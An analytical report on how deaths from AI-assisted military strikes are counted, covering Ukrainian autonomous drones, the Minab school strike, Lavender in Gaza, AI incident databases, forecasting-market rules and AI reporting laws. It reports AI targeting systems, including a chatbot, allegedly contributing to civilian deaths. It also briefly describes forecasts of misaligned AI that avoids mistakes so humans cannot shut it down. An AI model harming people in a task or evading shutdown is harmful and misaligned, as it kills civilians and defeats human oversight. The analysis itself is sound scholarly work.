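The drone in Zaporizhzhia did malfunction, since its operators presumably wanted it to reach the petrol station. It is harder to say whether the deaths were unintended. *Russian drones target Kyiv gas stations, aiming to rattle civilians* (Arhirova and Hatton, 2026) reports that Russian strikes on urban petrol stations had intensified in recent months, as part of a campaign to disrupt civilian life and weaken morale. Anyone who sends explosives to a working petrol station can expect to kill customers or staff. The malfunction changed where the drone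 exploded, but the attack would have endangered civilians anyway.

No one has shown that the Americans who struck the Minab school knew children were in the building, but the operators in Zaporizhzhia seem to have known what kind of place they were attacking. A rule that excludes deliberate attacks could therefore exclude these three deaths, while a rule based only on whether the system malfunctioned could include them. The soldiers' deaths would not count under either rule, but they would count under one that requires only that AI contributed.

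Some soldiers' deaths are also neither clearly intended nor clearly lawful. An army may not attack soldiers who are surrendering or too badly wounded to fight. A pilot watching the video may notice raised hands, but a drone that attacks every person it detects would need software that recognises surrender to spare them. Kokhanovskyy described no such feature, and said of his drones that "everything it sees will be killed". The piloted drones that arrived later could be used to count the bodies, but without video of the attack, there was no way to tell from them whether the men had tried to surrender.

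## What AI incident databases record

Databases of AI incidents include incidents from war, but nobody publishes a count of deaths from AI-assisted strikes. The AI Incident Database, a public archive launched in 2020, has an entry on Lavender and the Gospel and another on the Minab school. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich countries, runs a monitor with several entries on each. Researchers who add up the entries count events, so their totals don't show how many people died. One event can involve thousands of deaths or none.

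### The entries on Gaza and Minab

Entry 672 in the AI Incident Database covers Lavender, the Gospel, "Where's Daddy?" and an unnamed program for estimating civilian harm. The editors write that Lavender and the Gospel "may have contributed to strikes associated with high civilian casualties" and that the extent of human oversight is disputed. They do not give a death toll. The entry draws on nine reports, including Abraham's investigation and the IDF's reply to The Guardian.

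The AI Incident Database's title for *Incident 672* used to be stronger. In a copy from May 2025, it was "Lavender AI System Reportedly Directs Gaza Strikes with High Civilian Casualty Rate". "Directs" would suit an autonomous weapon better than a decision-support system, and the current title has "Reportedly Used in Gaza Targeting Operations" instead.

*Incident 1492* in the AI Incident Database gives a toll of at least 150 civilians for Minab. The editors list Maven and Claude as the systems allegedly implicated, but write only that Maven "was used in the campaign's targeting workflow". Officials went further in September, when they told Bloomberg that Maven had recommended the school as a target.

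The OECD monitor's entries are more direct. According to the summary in *Israel's AI-Driven Targeting in Gaza Leads to Mass Civilian Casualties*, Israel's military used AI systems such as Lavender "to generate kill lists", and this led to air strikes with high civilian casualties. The entry lists "Physical (death)" among the harms, again without giving a number of deaths.

At least four of the monitor's entries cover the Minab strike: the OECD's *AI-Assisted Targeting by Project Maven Leads to Civilian Deaths in Iran*, *AI Targeting Error Leads to Civilian Deaths in Iran* (2026), *US Military Uses Palantir AI System in Iran War* (2026) and *Anthropic's Claude AI Implicated in Deadly Iranian School Attack* (2026). They differ on which system was involved and how many people died.

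| Entry | AI's part in the strike | Deaths at the school | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database, no. 1492 | Maven and Claude allegedly implicated | at least 150 | Incident |
| OECD, on Project Maven | Maven's recommendations "contributed to a mistaken attack" | over 175 | Incident |
| OECD, 18 March 2026 | A system, reportedly Claude, "caused a fatal targeting error" | 165–180 | Hazard |
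| OECD, 14 April 2026 | Maven's recommendations "used in real attacks" | no figure | Incident |
| OECD, 9 June 2026 | Claude "reportedly involved" | around 120 children | Incident |

The death tolls in the OECD monitor's entries add up to at least 460, about three times the UN's count of 157, because several entries include the same children.

### How an event gets into each database

The AI Incident Database defines an incident as "an alleged harm or near harm event to people, property, or the environment" in which an AI system is implicated. Most of the evidence comes from news reports, though court filings and other public documents also qualify. Human editors decide what to include. The *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) tells them to ask whether the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the system, which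 is a loose version of the but-for test. The AI need not have malfunctioned or been the main cause, and the harm may be deliberate.

The test is hard to apply to Minab because the US might have attacked the compound without Maven. But the database's editors record allegations without deciding whether they are true, so they can include a case based on a credible report.

Entry 672 is borderline for a different reason. Under the guide, editors should normally leave out aggregate claims that they cannot break down into identifiable events, unless the claims describe a bounded episode. Nobody has publicly tied a particular strike in Gaza to Lavender, so the entry fits the guide only if a bombing campaign counts as a bounded episode.

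The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* also defines an incident broadly, as an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system "directly or indirectly leads to" harm, such as injury or a violation of human rights. If the harm has not happened but plausibly could, the event is a hazard. The word "indirectly" extends the definition to decision-support systems. Neither database's definition makes an exception for war.

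The OECD uses software to sort news reports. A news service called Event Registry processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same event. OpenAI language models then label each group, and each article in it, as describing an incident, a hazard or neither. The event gets the most common label among its articles. Another model writes the title and summary from three of the articles, chosen partly by the ranking of their outlets.

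This procedure probably explains why the OECD entry of 18 March reports 165–180 deaths but is labelled a "hazard", on the grounds that "no direct harm or incident has occurred". The entry has six Italian articles, most of them about Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon. The software labelled three of them hazards, two background information, and only one, about a fatal targeting error, an incident. The summary seems to have come from that last article and the label from the others.

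The duplicates probably arose because journalists wrote about Minab for months, while the software adds articles to an event for only four days. The OECD warns that later articles are "likely to be misclassified as a separate event".

Each of these entries is marked "AI generated" and has a notice that the information does not represent the official views of the OECD or its member countries. The OECD also does not independently verify the news articles. It would therefore be wrong to cite the March entry as an OECD finding that Claude caused the strike.

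A narrower definition could exclude more military deaths. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group at Georgetown University, has classified some of the AI Incident Database's entries. It counts a harm as an AI harm only if someone can link it directly to the AI system's behaviour. The database's *CSETv1 Charts* show two defence incidents, one of which meets this definition. It is debatable whether a strike would meet it if an officer had approved the software's recommendation.

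### Why the totals miss the deaths

The AI Incident Database dates entry 672 to 3 April 2024, the day Abraham's investigation appeared. The bombing had begun almost six months earlier, so an annual chart would show strikes from both 2023 and 2024 as a single incident in 2024.

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual survey of the field, reports 233 incidents for 2024 and 362 for 2025, based on the AI Incident Database. Entry 672 is one of the 233, or 0.4%. If the strikes it covers killed 5,000 people (an invented figure in line with the "thousands" that Abraham's sources described) and each of the other 232 incidents killed one person, entry 672 would account for 96% of the deaths. One death per incident is probably too high, since only 8 of the 100 incidents in *CSETv0*, an early set of labels for the database, involved any deaths. The report's chart counts incidents, so it would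 look the same if the strikes had killed 50 people.

The Minab strike counts as one incident, and so does a much smaller harm that the editors linked to it. The second entry concerns two chatbots, Gemini and Grok, which reportedly misidentified a genuine photograph of the victims' graveyard as a picture of an unrelated disaster.

The OECD monitor's totals overcount some events and undercount others. The Minab strike appears in at least four entries, while a single entry, *Palantir AI Systems Used in Israeli Military Operations Causing Civilian Harm*, covers operations in Gaza, Iran and Lebanon. The number of entries depends more on how journalists covered an event than on how many people died. The site's running total, about 19,438 in late November 2026, also includes hazards, which have not yet caused harm.

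Atherton and McGregor warn researchers not to treat the AI Incident Database as a complete census. But other organisations republish its annual figures, as Our World in Data does in *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies*. Someone who sees only the chart could easily mistake a rise in recorded incidents for a rise in harm.

### Whether any tracker adds up deaths

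None of the main projects built on these databases appears to publish a total. The closest is the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker*, which rates the severity of each incident. According to the initiative's *How is AI harming us?*, the tracker covers 1,600 incidents from the AI Incident Database. Military cases are included, and users can filter the initiative's charts by impact on national security.

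*Scalable AI Incident Classification* (Mylius, 2025) explains how the tool works. A language model summarises the reports on an incident and lists the harms. It then rates the severity of each harm from that list alone, because commentary in the original reports had led to errors. The tracker now has 13 categories of harm, each with five levels from negligible to catastrophic. Users can find the worst incidents from these levels but cannot convert them into a number of deaths.

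CSET's early labels included a field for lives lost, but its main values were "true" and "false", so a strike that killed one person and a campaign that killed thousands would both be recorded as "true".

The AI Index counts entry 672 in its chart, but none of the three incidents that Stanford HAI describes in detail is military. They are a chatbot's antisemitic posts, romance scams that used deepfakes of a Chinese actor, and fake shopping websites. AIAAIC (AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies) is a separate public repository. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) describes it as an index of similar public reports compiled by different methods. By that description, it is also a list of cases and would not in itself give a death toll.

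Automatic labels are a poor guide to whether AI was the primary cause. In the May 2025 copy of entry 672, software labeled the main cause "Human" and the type of risk as a lack of capability or robustness. In a later Japanese-language copy, the AI Incident Database's *インシデント 672*, the main cause is labeled "AI" and the risk is labeled as weapons and mass harm. Editors had added two articles and reworded the description between the two copies, but in both versions of the entry, people had approved the strikes.

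### Proposals for recording deaths better

Databases could grade incidents by severity. The OECD's *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (2024) proposes two grades above an ordinary incident, the "serious AI incident" and the "AI disaster". The monitor's entries on Gaza and Minab use neither grade. The Gaza entry and the June entry on Minab list their severity as "AI incident".

The main objection is that people disagree about how severe incidents are. In a pilot study for the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026), two expert reviewers independently rated ten incidents in ten categories of harm. Their agreement score was 0.31, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The tracker's developers say their model agrees with expert consensus about as well as two experts agree with each other, but this evidence suggests that is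 a low standard.

The objection is weaker for deaths than for other harms. Mylius's spot checks suggested that about 20% of incidents had a severity rating one or two points away from a human's, but these differences were less common in categories based on quantities. Reviewers can probably agree more easily on whether a strike killed many people than on how badly a chatbot damaged democratic norms.

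A field for the lowest and highest credible death tolls would be more informative than a grade. For Minab, editors could enter 156 to 182. For entry 672, they would have to leave the field blank or enter "thousands". A total calculated from this field could look precise while omitting the largest case in the database.

Editors could also split campaigns into individual strikes. Paeth and colleagues discuss a similar choice in a Dutch scandal, in which an algorithm contributed to false fraud accusations against families who received childcare benefits. Editors could treat the scandal as one incident or record each family's case separately. The current guide allows a record for a whole campaign alongside records for events within it, if each event is documented and useful to look up by itself. The strike that killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi in Iraq seems to qualify for its own record.

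Splitting would not yet work for Gaza, because the army has not disclosed which strikes the software recommended. Even if it did, splitting could distort the charts. A thousand new entries would raise the 2024 total from 233 to more than 1,200 solely because events were counted differently. Atherton and McGregor tell editors not to create entries merely to multiply records. The database can instead group similar events under the first one as "variants", which avoids the increase but puts many deaths back under one entry.

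Editors could also grade their confidence that AI was involved. Paeth and colleagues describe a taxonomy of AI failures in which annotators separate known technical causes from those that are only likely or possible. On a similar scale for AI's involvement, the Barisha van case would probably rank above the strike that killed al-Rawi, and researchers could report deaths at each level separately.

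A confidence grade would partly measure secrecy, because the most secretive militaries would have the fewest deaths in the high-confidence group, even if they relied heavily on AI.

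## What disaster forecasts count as a death caused by AI

People who write forecast questions have to set their rules before an event, while editors of incident databases decide afterward what to record. Most of the forecast rules exclude deaths that an armed force intended. Several of the questions attracted fewer than ten traders, so their odds are little more than those traders' opinions. The wording is more useful because it shows which deaths each writer meant to count.

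### Forecasts about weapons

The Future of Life Institute's *Autonomous Weapons Open Letter* (2015), which more than 34,000 people have signed, is one of the best-known early warnings. The signatories predicted that weapons able to select and attack targets by themselves would be feasible within years rather than decades. They thought that if any major power pressed ahead with developing them, an arms race was virtually inevitable, and the weapons would become so cheap that terrorists, dictators and warlords would get hold of them. They considered such weapons ideal for assassinations and for killing members of a particular ethnic group, but did not predict how many people would die.

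The feasibility forecast has held up fairly well, given reports of such weapons in Libya in 2020 and in Ukraine a few years later. But the letter's definition excludes cruise missiles, and remotely piloted drones if people make all the targeting decisions. The letter therefore did not describe decision-support systems, which have probably contributed to most of the deaths so far.

Two years later the institute and the computer scientist Stuart Russell released *Slaughterbots*, an eight-minute film about palm-sized drones that recognise faces and carry small explosive charges. In the film, a technology executive claims that a $25 million order of drones could kill half a city. Unknown attackers then use the drones against politicians and student activists. The defence analyst Paul Scharre objected that people could stop such drones with simple defences such as chicken wire. Russell and three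 colleagues replied that autonomous weapons could still become weapons of mass destruction, because an attacker could launch any number of them.

The Metaculus question *Will "slaughterbots" kill at least 50 people outside a military conflict*, by Wombat, takes its name from the film and has a deadline of 2035. The forecast was 68% in about November 2024, when 53 people had taken part. By October 2025 it was 80%, according to a list beside an older question, *Of the top 10 AI companies, how many will pledge*, by Anthony (2018). *What happens when war gets automated?*, an essay from the donor-advising charity Founders Pledge, gave it as 75% some time after April 2026.

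So even a question about killer drones excludes deaths in war. If a drone chose and killed 50 soldiers in Ukraine, the answer would not change. The restriction fits the film, which is about assassination and terror, and Founders Pledge's fear that cheap automated killing will spread beyond the battlefield. An earlier Metaculus question on whether an autonomous assassination would occur by 2025 resolved No in January 2025.

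Founders Pledge considers that a close call, because "slaughterbots are a regular feature of Ukraine's battlefields". The evidence doesn't fully support this, since most Ukrainian drones still seem to need a pilot. Its cost comparison has the same problem. It had cited an estimate that AI could bring the cost of killing a person in war below $400, and it now puts the cost for Ukraine's drones at around $1,000, but that figure mostly reflects how cheap small drones are, with or without AI.

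Forecasters also seem to set a high bar for what counts as an autonomous weapon. In May 2025 Metaculus opened a question on when a G20 country would first field lethal AI weapons that work without human involvement. The median answer of 17 forecasters was May 2031, and they gave a one-in-four chance of a date before late April 2029. Russia, a G20 member, was reportedly launching dozens of drones a day that selected their own targets in May 2025. The forecasters may have doubted the reports or thought that test flights in small groups did not amount to fielding a weapon.

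### Malfunctions and intended strikes

Whether a military strike could count usually depends on a question's general rules, because most questions about AI disasters are not specifically about weapons. Metaculus has two questions about an event before 2032 "precipitated by AI malfunction". One requires at least 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage, and the other at least 1,000 deaths or $200 billion, in 2021 dollars. Both require an AI system to behave unexpectedly, which rules out strikes that go as planned.

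In October 2025 the forecasts were 80% for the lower threshold (141 forecasters) and 40% for the higher one (41 forecasters), as listed beside dschwarz and will_aldred's question on cyberattacks. A year earlier the forecast for the higher threshold was 25%, according to a comment collected by Samotsvety (2024), a group of forecasters. All these figures predate the strike on the Minab school.

Manifold's *What AI safety incidents will occur in 2025?* has the plainest rule about weapons. One of its predictions was a deadly incident involving autonomous military equipment, which traders gave a 56% chance. A single death would be enough, but the author, who uses the name ProjectVictory, wrote that a "system killing its intended target doesn't count as an incident". The rule excludes a drone that kills the enemy soldiers it was looking for, though one that killed soldiers on its own side could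 count. When a trader suggested that reports from Ukraine might already qualify, ProjectVictory asked for a link to a specific case and repeated the rule.

Oleg Eterevsky's Manifold market on an incident with 100 deaths or $1 billion in losses is unusual in giving a military example. A strike by AI-led military hardware counts if it was "unintended by its operators" and would not have happened under manual direction. Eterevsky does not explain whether "unintended" refers to the strike itself or to its victims, which would matter for a case like Minab. If a commander means to destroy a barracks and the building turns out to be a hospital, the commander intended the strike but not the deaths of the people inside.

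A disaster that someone intended can still count in this market. In February 2025 Eterevsky clarified that a disaster counts if a person tells an AI to cause one and leaves the planning to the AI, but not if the AI serves only as something like a research assistant. A commander who gives a group of drones an area to search and a type of target has also left much of the decision to software. The resulting deaths might therefore count under the clarification, although the military example would exclude them because the commander wanted them.

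Manifold's *Will we see the first lethal strike by generative AI before 2027?* reverses the malfunction rule by excluding deaths from software bugs, mechanical failures and most unintended targeting. To count, a generative AI system, such as a large language model, must pick out a person and carry out the strike without a human giving the final command. Five traders put the chance at 11%. The rules differ because the Metaculus writer wanted to know whether AI systems will fail badly, while the Manifold writer wanted to know whether armies will let AI decide to kill.

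### Human approval and human negligence

In November 2024 the computer scientist Nicholas Carlini published *You should forecast the future of AI*, a questionnaire of about 30 forecasts. He wanted people to commit to predictions that could turn out wrong, instead of vague claims such as "AIs can never reason" (Carlini, 2024). One item was how many thousands of deaths, or billions of dollars in damage, an AI system would cause within a three-day period by 2027. The harm counts only if the AI is legally or morally at fault.

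Manifold's *Thousands of deaths / billions of dollars in damage caused by AI* reproduces Carlini's example of a bridge that an AI system designed. If the bridge collapses, the deaths count if nobody reviewed the design. They do not count if an engineer who knew that the system could make mistakes reviewed the design and signed it off, because the collapse is then the engineer's fault.

An officer who approves a nominated target is in much the same position as the engineer. But Carlini does not specify how thorough the review has to be, and an engineer can sign a drawing after checking every load or after glancing at it for 20 seconds. Read literally, the rule would let any organisation attribute deaths to its staff instead of the AI by adding a token approval. The reference to moral fault leaves some room to disregard a sham review, but forecasters could not know in advance which reviews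 Carlini would consider shams.

Eterevsky similarly hesitated to blame the AI for faulty code written by a chatbot if a person had reviewed, edited and submitted it. But when a trader described people who had failed to check on an AI even though their contract required it, Eterevsky called that "a clear YES".

On Metaculus, that same failure would have the opposite effect, because the two malfunction questions exclude disasters caused by human negligence, including a failure to monitor the AI properly. ProjectVictory similarly excludes incidents caused by operator error, and Manifold's *Before what year will a Rogue Artificial Intelligence cause at least one million deaths* excludes cases in which the operators knew of the risks and ignored them.

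Excluding deaths that involve negligence could rule out almost any accident with a machine, because investigators can nearly always find somebody who should have noticed the problem. The failures reported at Minab included several that somebody should have noticed. Applied strictly, the rule leaves only disasters that happened under competent supervision. This is useful for judging whether supervision works, but less useful for estimating how many people AI will kill, because poor supervision is one of the most likely causes of those deaths.

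The Manifold user scrooge mcduck, who wrote a series of markets on how many people an AI disaster will kill, treats negligence as a matter of degree. A trader asked about a laboratory that uses AI to design a bioweapon and then causes a pandemic. In *scrooge mcduck's shortform*, scrooge mcduck answered that an obvious blunder by the staff or a poor safety record would make the event count less as an AI disaster, and that it would count more if the AI's work explained why the disease was so infectious or deadly. This is probably closer to how people judge such cases, but traders cannot tell how much negligence would rule an event out.

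Manifold's *Does an AI disaster kill at least 10,000,000 people before 2040?*, part of the same series, requires the AI to have acted in a way that most smart people would call malicious, reckless or poorly judged. An event doesn't count if the AI was "correctly following orders" from a person with the authority to give them. Military officers usually have that authority, so the rule excludes most strikes that go as planned. A strike could still count if the AI was told to find tanks and picked out tractors, because it would not have followed its orders correctly.

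The rogue-AI market is stricter. It excludes all deaths that result from human decisions in which AI was merely a tool or assistant, and gives war as an example. Deaths that followed from an AI's wrong recommendation would presumably also be excluded if a person had accepted the recommendation.

Manifold's *Will AI be blamed for ≥1,000 deaths by end of 2035?* has the broadest wording. It uses a definition from the MIT AI Risk Initiative that covers accidental and deliberate deaths from the "use or misuse" of an AI system and includes weapons among its examples. AI must be a primary cause, but people may share responsibility unless the report on the event attributes it solely to human error. The question's author also accepts cases in which people followed a specific operational decision from an AI system, such as "safe to proceed", and a recommendation to strike a building is similar.

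This author also requires a public source for the blame, either an official report or an article from a major news organisation. That is a practical way to avoid arguments about causation, but it makes the outcome depend on what armies disclose. If nobody outside the military learns that software recommended a target, no public source can blame it.

### The type of AI and the number of events

Some writers also require the AI to be advanced. Eterevsky excludes ordinary software bugs and simple, narrow machine-learning models, such as those that recognise speech or printed text. The market on generative AI excludes standard computer vision, including programs that draw boxes around objects and label them. Many drones with terminal guidance probably use roughly this kind of vision software. A program like Lavender might also be too narrow to count under Eterevsky's criteria.

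There is good reason to limit which systems count as AI. Maas, Lucero-Matteucci and Cooke (2023), in *Military Artificial Intelligence as a Contributor to Global Catastrophic Risk*, trace the use of weapons that need no guidance after launch to the Second World War, when torpedoes homed in on sound. If those torpedoes counted as AI, a forecast about AI disasters would have come true before anyone used the term "AI". But how advanced a model is remains a poor guide to how many people it can help to kill. A simple classifier that scores an entire population can nominate more people as targets than a sophisticated language model that summarises a few reports.

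Rules about the number of events matter even more in war, where deaths usually accumulate over many strikes. Eterevsky counts damage from only one event, while Carlini allows three days. Suppose strikes on targets recommended by software kill 50 people a day for 200 days. The total is 10,000, but no three-day period has more than 150 deaths, and no single strike kills 100.

Other forecasts allow deaths from separate incidents to be added together, within limits. In scrooge mcduck's series, deaths over several months count together if the same glitch caused them. The rogue-AI market combines incidents within 365 days, even if they involve different AI systems. The market with MIT's definition requires one incident or a clearly linked chain, but a December 2025 clarification says that deaths from a fleet of self-driving cars could together reach 1,000 over the years. If crashes by one company's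 cars count as a chain, strikes recommended by one army's program probably should too.

This disagreement reflects two different ideas of a disaster. A commenter on the Manifold question *Will there be more than 1 year of more than 100 attributable "agentic" deaths from AI* asked whether 100 deaths from AI medical errors over months or years would be enough, or whether AI had to "blow up an office building". Gradual harm may kill more people, but a sudden event is easier to recognise and more likely to alarm the public.

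### Why question writers leave out war

The people who wrote these questions mostly wanted to learn whether humans can keep AI under control. Carlini's stated reason was that people may trust AI with more and more important decisions, and need to know how much damage it could do if it failed. Carlini also mentioned the fear that AI systems could intentionally cause mass destruction because they are "misaligned", meaning they pursue goals their developers did not want. The rogue-AI market's creator cites the same fear. An air strike that kills its intended targets is not evidence that an AI system failed or was misaligned.

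ProjectVictory wanted most of the 2025 predictions to count as true only if "something new happened". A trader objected that causes are never as direct and unambiguous as the rules demanded, so nothing would ever qualify. ProjectVictory replied that official confirmation of AI's direct involvement would be enough. Nobody would have to prove that the incident could not have happened without AI, since that "would require unreasonable amounts of speculation". Eterevsky does require this proof, which would be very hard to find for a secret military operation.

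The most developed reason comes from scrooge mcduck, who thinks markets on human extinction are uninformative because nobody could collect the winnings. The series is an attempt to measure the same risk through smaller disasters. It assumes that deaths from AI follow something like a power law, as deaths from plagues and wars do: small disasters are common and large ones are rare, but the largest are vastly worse than the middling ones. If so, the odds of small disasters help to estimate the odds of large ones. At one point traders gave these probabilities for a disaster before 2040:

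| Deaths | Probability |
|---|---|
| 100 | 78% |
| 1,000 | 60% |
| 10,000 | 36% |
| 100,000 | 29% |
| 1 million | 25% |
| 10 million | 18% |
| 100 million | 16% |
| 1 billion | 7% |

If every death to which software contributed could count, and a military campaign counted as one disaster, the strikes in Gaza might already have passed 1,000 deaths. The first two probabilities in this table would then be close to 100%, even if no AI system had ever done anything its operators did not want. The probability of a billion deaths would hardly change, so the shape of the curve would no longer help to estimate it.

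This argument assumes that small and large disasters have similar causes, and some of the people most worried about AI think they don't. In *Will there be warning shots?* (2025), part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares expect a superintelligent AI, one far more capable than people, to avoid clumsy mistakes that would let humans shut it down. They conclude that "clear AI disasters probably won't implicate superintelligence," because a disaster that people survive and can study would almost certainly come from a much weaker system.

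They give the example of a terrorist who uses AI to make a bioweapon. AI companies might respond that the real danger was AI in the wrong hands and that they should hurry to build better defences. Yudkowsky appears to have raised a similar doubt in a comment under Manifold's *Before 2030 AI causes death of more than 5% of humans*. He apparently suggested that the most likely way for this to happen was for someone to create a pandemic with AI that was not superintelligent, and asked, "Would that even count?"

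If Yudkowsky and Soares are right, excluding war does much less to make these forecasts informative, because a malfunction that killed 1,000 people would also be weak evidence about superintelligence. By contrast, scrooge mcduck doubts that the world will go from a few deaths in self-driving cars straight to everyone dying, and thinks people who expect this have too little evidence to abandon the usual curve. Nobody can settle this from past disasters, because there has been no superintelligence.

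Small disasters could still matter for politics. Yudkowsky and Soares note that the United States responded to the attacks of 11 September 2001 by overthrowing the largely unrelated government of Iraq, because some officials already wanted to. Similarly, a disaster caused by a weak AI system might lead to a ban on superintelligence if enough officials were already prepared to push for one. To predict that kind of reaction, forecasters mainly need to know whether the public would blame AI, and a strike on a school could provoke more blame than a technical failure in a power grid. The market that uses MIT's definition depends on published blame, so it suits this purpose better than the malfunction questions do.

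### Military AI as a source of catastrophe

Excluding war is harder to justify if war is one of the main ways AI could cause a catastrophe. Maas and colleagues found that researchers studying global catastrophic risks had paid relatively little attention to military uses of AI. Most had focused on future systems with general abilities, developed outside the armed forces.

Maas and colleagues define a global catastrophe as an event, or a series of directly connected events, that kills at least one million people across several regions within a few years. They do not think autonomous weapons are likely to do this in the near term, given their cost and the number manufacturers could produce. They are much more worried about AI used in, around or against nuclear weapons, and outline six hypothetical scenarios in which it makes nuclear escalation more likely.

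Suppose that software wrongly reports incoming missiles, and an officer with a few minutes to decide believes the report and launches a counter-attack that kills millions of people. These deaths would probably not count in the rogue-AI market, because a person made the decision and AI was a tool. Under Carlini's rule, the fault might lie with the officer. Under Metaculus's rules, the false alarm would be a malfunction, but the deaths would not count if the officer had been negligent. A forecast of AI catastrophes that left out this case would be badly incomplete.

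Excluding deaths that an army intended is easier to defend than excluding every death that followed a human decision. An intended death shows how people used a tool, but a mistaken decision based on a machine's output is evidence of automation bias, which could also affect decisions in a nuclear command centre. A targeting error that kills 150 people is far below the threshold of one million deaths, but it may be more relevant to the risk of nuclear war than a self-driving car crash is.

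The neglect that Maas and colleagues described looks more serious now than it did in 2023. They cited the view that most military AI was in its infancy and would be used for logistics and training rather than on the battlefield. Within about three years, the Israeli and American militaries had used software to help find thousands of targets.

Other experts treat weapons as part of AI risk. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a three-round survey of 272 experts in late 2025. They placed weapons and cyberattacks, including chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, among the five risks likely to cause the most severe harm in the next five years. They estimated that, without new safety measures, 18 of the 24 risks in the survey each had a more than 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030, such as more than a million deaths or $100 billion in losses.

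The experts and skilled forecasters surveyed for the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) disagreed about how to separate AI from other causes. They estimated the risk of a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity, first from any cause and then from AI. The median expert attributed about two-thirds of the risk this century to AI if it progresses rapidly, and roughly 30% if it progresses slowly. Those who gave AI a larger share argued that it is becoming so entangled with every route to catastrophe that it is hard to imagine a catastrophe without it. On their view, a nuclear war between armies that rely on AI would be an AI catastrophe almost by definition. Others thought the dangers that do not depend on AI were substantial.

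Separate forecasts would probably work better than a single compromise. One could cover AI systems that act against their operators' wishes, another mistaken attacks to which AI contributed, and a third all deaths in AI-assisted strikes. Readers could then see which risk had changed. Some writers already divide the subject by who does the killing. For example, a Manifold market asked whether an AI model would kill an American by the end of 2024, either by itself or when used by a non-state actor, which included terrorists and criminals but not governments. Traders put the chance at 8%.

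### How much the wording changes the odds

The table compares questions with similar thresholds. "Undated" means that the odds have no known date.

| Question | Deaths, or damage | Deadline | Odds | Date of odds | Do intended deaths in war count? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, AI malfunction | 100, or $1 billion | before 2032 | 80% | October 2025 | No |
| Eterevsky's market | 100, or $1 billion | end of 2030 | 71% | October 2025 | Apparently not |
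| Metaculus, AI malfunction | 1,000, or $200 billion | before 2032 | 40% | October 2025 | No |
| scrooge mcduck's series | 1,000 | before 2040 | 60% | Undated | Not if the AI correctly followed orders |
| Market with MIT's definition | 1,000 | end of 2035 | 73% | December 2025 or later | Yes, if AI was a primary cause |
| Rogue-AI market | 1 million | before 2030 | 3% | Undated | No |
| Manifold, disaster attributable to AI | 1 million, or $100 billion | before 2030 | 32% | about early 2025 | Yes |

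The fairest comparison is between scrooge mcduck's market on 1,000 deaths and the one with MIT's definition, because neither includes financial damage. The odds in the market with MIT's definition are 13 percentage points higher, even though its deadline is four years earlier, which should make them lower. Its broader wording is a likely reason. At least one trader bet on it because of AI weapons in Ukraine.

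The gap is still weak evidence. Only six people had traded in the market with MIT's definition, and that definition also covers terrorism and self-driving car crashes. The odds in these markets also move when the wording stays the same. Between July and October 2025, the chance of a qualifying incident by the end of 2026 fell from 34% to 25% in Eterevsky's market on Manifold, while the chance by the end of 2030 stayed at 71%.

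The gap between the two questions on a million deaths is much wider, with odds of 32% if use in conflict counts and 3% if it doesn't, but most of it could come from a clause about damage. The question with the higher odds also counts a disaster that causes $100 billion in damage, which is far more likely than one that kills a million people. A severe cyberattack might cause that much damage without killing anyone. Nobody can work out from the odds alone how much of the gap comes from this clause.

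Dividing the damage in each threshold by the deaths gives the sum that the writer treated as equivalent to one death. This sum varies widely, from $100,000 in the survey of 272 experts to $1 million in Carlini's question, $10 million in Eterevsky's, $200 million in the higher of the two Metaculus thresholds and $2 billion in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey. The lower the sum, the more likely an event is to qualify through damage alone. The probability that an AI malfunction will kill 100 people must therefore be lower than the 80% on Metaculus.

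A forecasting question that counts deaths in war can still have low odds. Manifold's *Will autonomous drone swarms kill over a thousand soldiers* covered only the war between Russia and Ukraine, and its odds in 2024 were 23%. A swarm qualified only if at least five drones acted together, each autonomously. Far more than 1,000 soldiers have died in drone attacks, but a human pilot controlled most of those drones, so a strict rule about autonomy can exclude as many deaths as a rule about war.

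The newest forecast is the most open to interpretation. Between 19 May and 10 June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked for the probability of an "AI-driven event" that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. The median expert answered 62%, the median superforecaster (someone with an excellent forecasting record) 70%, and the median member of the public 35%. When asked how such an event might happen, forecasters most often named errors in critical infrastructure and cyberattacks, followed by autonomous or AI-assisted military systems, so many of them evidently believed that a military strike could count.

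But both groups of specialists gave only a one-in-four chance that the event, if it ever happened, would happen by 2031. Multiplying the medians gives a probability of about 16% to 18% by that year. The Minab strike had killed three times the required number of people less than three months before the survey began. If the forecasters had considered such strikes AI-driven, they would probably have given a higher figure. They may have expected "AI-driven" to require more than a recommendation to a human commander. They may also have doubted that AI played any part at Minab, since officials did not tell Bloomberg about Maven's recommendation until September.

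## Laws on AI harm that leave out military use

The European Union, California and New York have passed AI laws that require companies to report deaths to the government, but the requirement doesn't cover most deaths in war. A Council of Europe treaty on AI excludes national defence altogether.

| Law | Threshold | Exclusion | Who must report |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | One death | Systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes | Provider of a high-risk system, within 10 days of learning of the incident |
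| Council of Europe convention | No number of deaths | National defence; states may also leave out national security | Depends on each state's own measures |
| California's SB 53 | More than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in damage | Lawful activity of the federal government | Developer of a frontier model, within 15 days of discovering the incident |
| New York's RAISE Act | Same as California | Same as California | Developer of a frontier model, within 72 hours of having good reason to believe an incident occurred |

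### Europe's low threshold and broad exclusion

The AI Act defines a "serious incident" as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that "directly or indirectly leads to" certain harms, including the death of one person. The word "indirectly" could cover software that recommends a target to an officer. Under the European Commission's *Article 73*, the provider of a high-risk system must report a death as soon as it suspects the system was a cause. The report goes to the market surveillance authority (the regulator that checks products on sale) in the country where the incident occurred.

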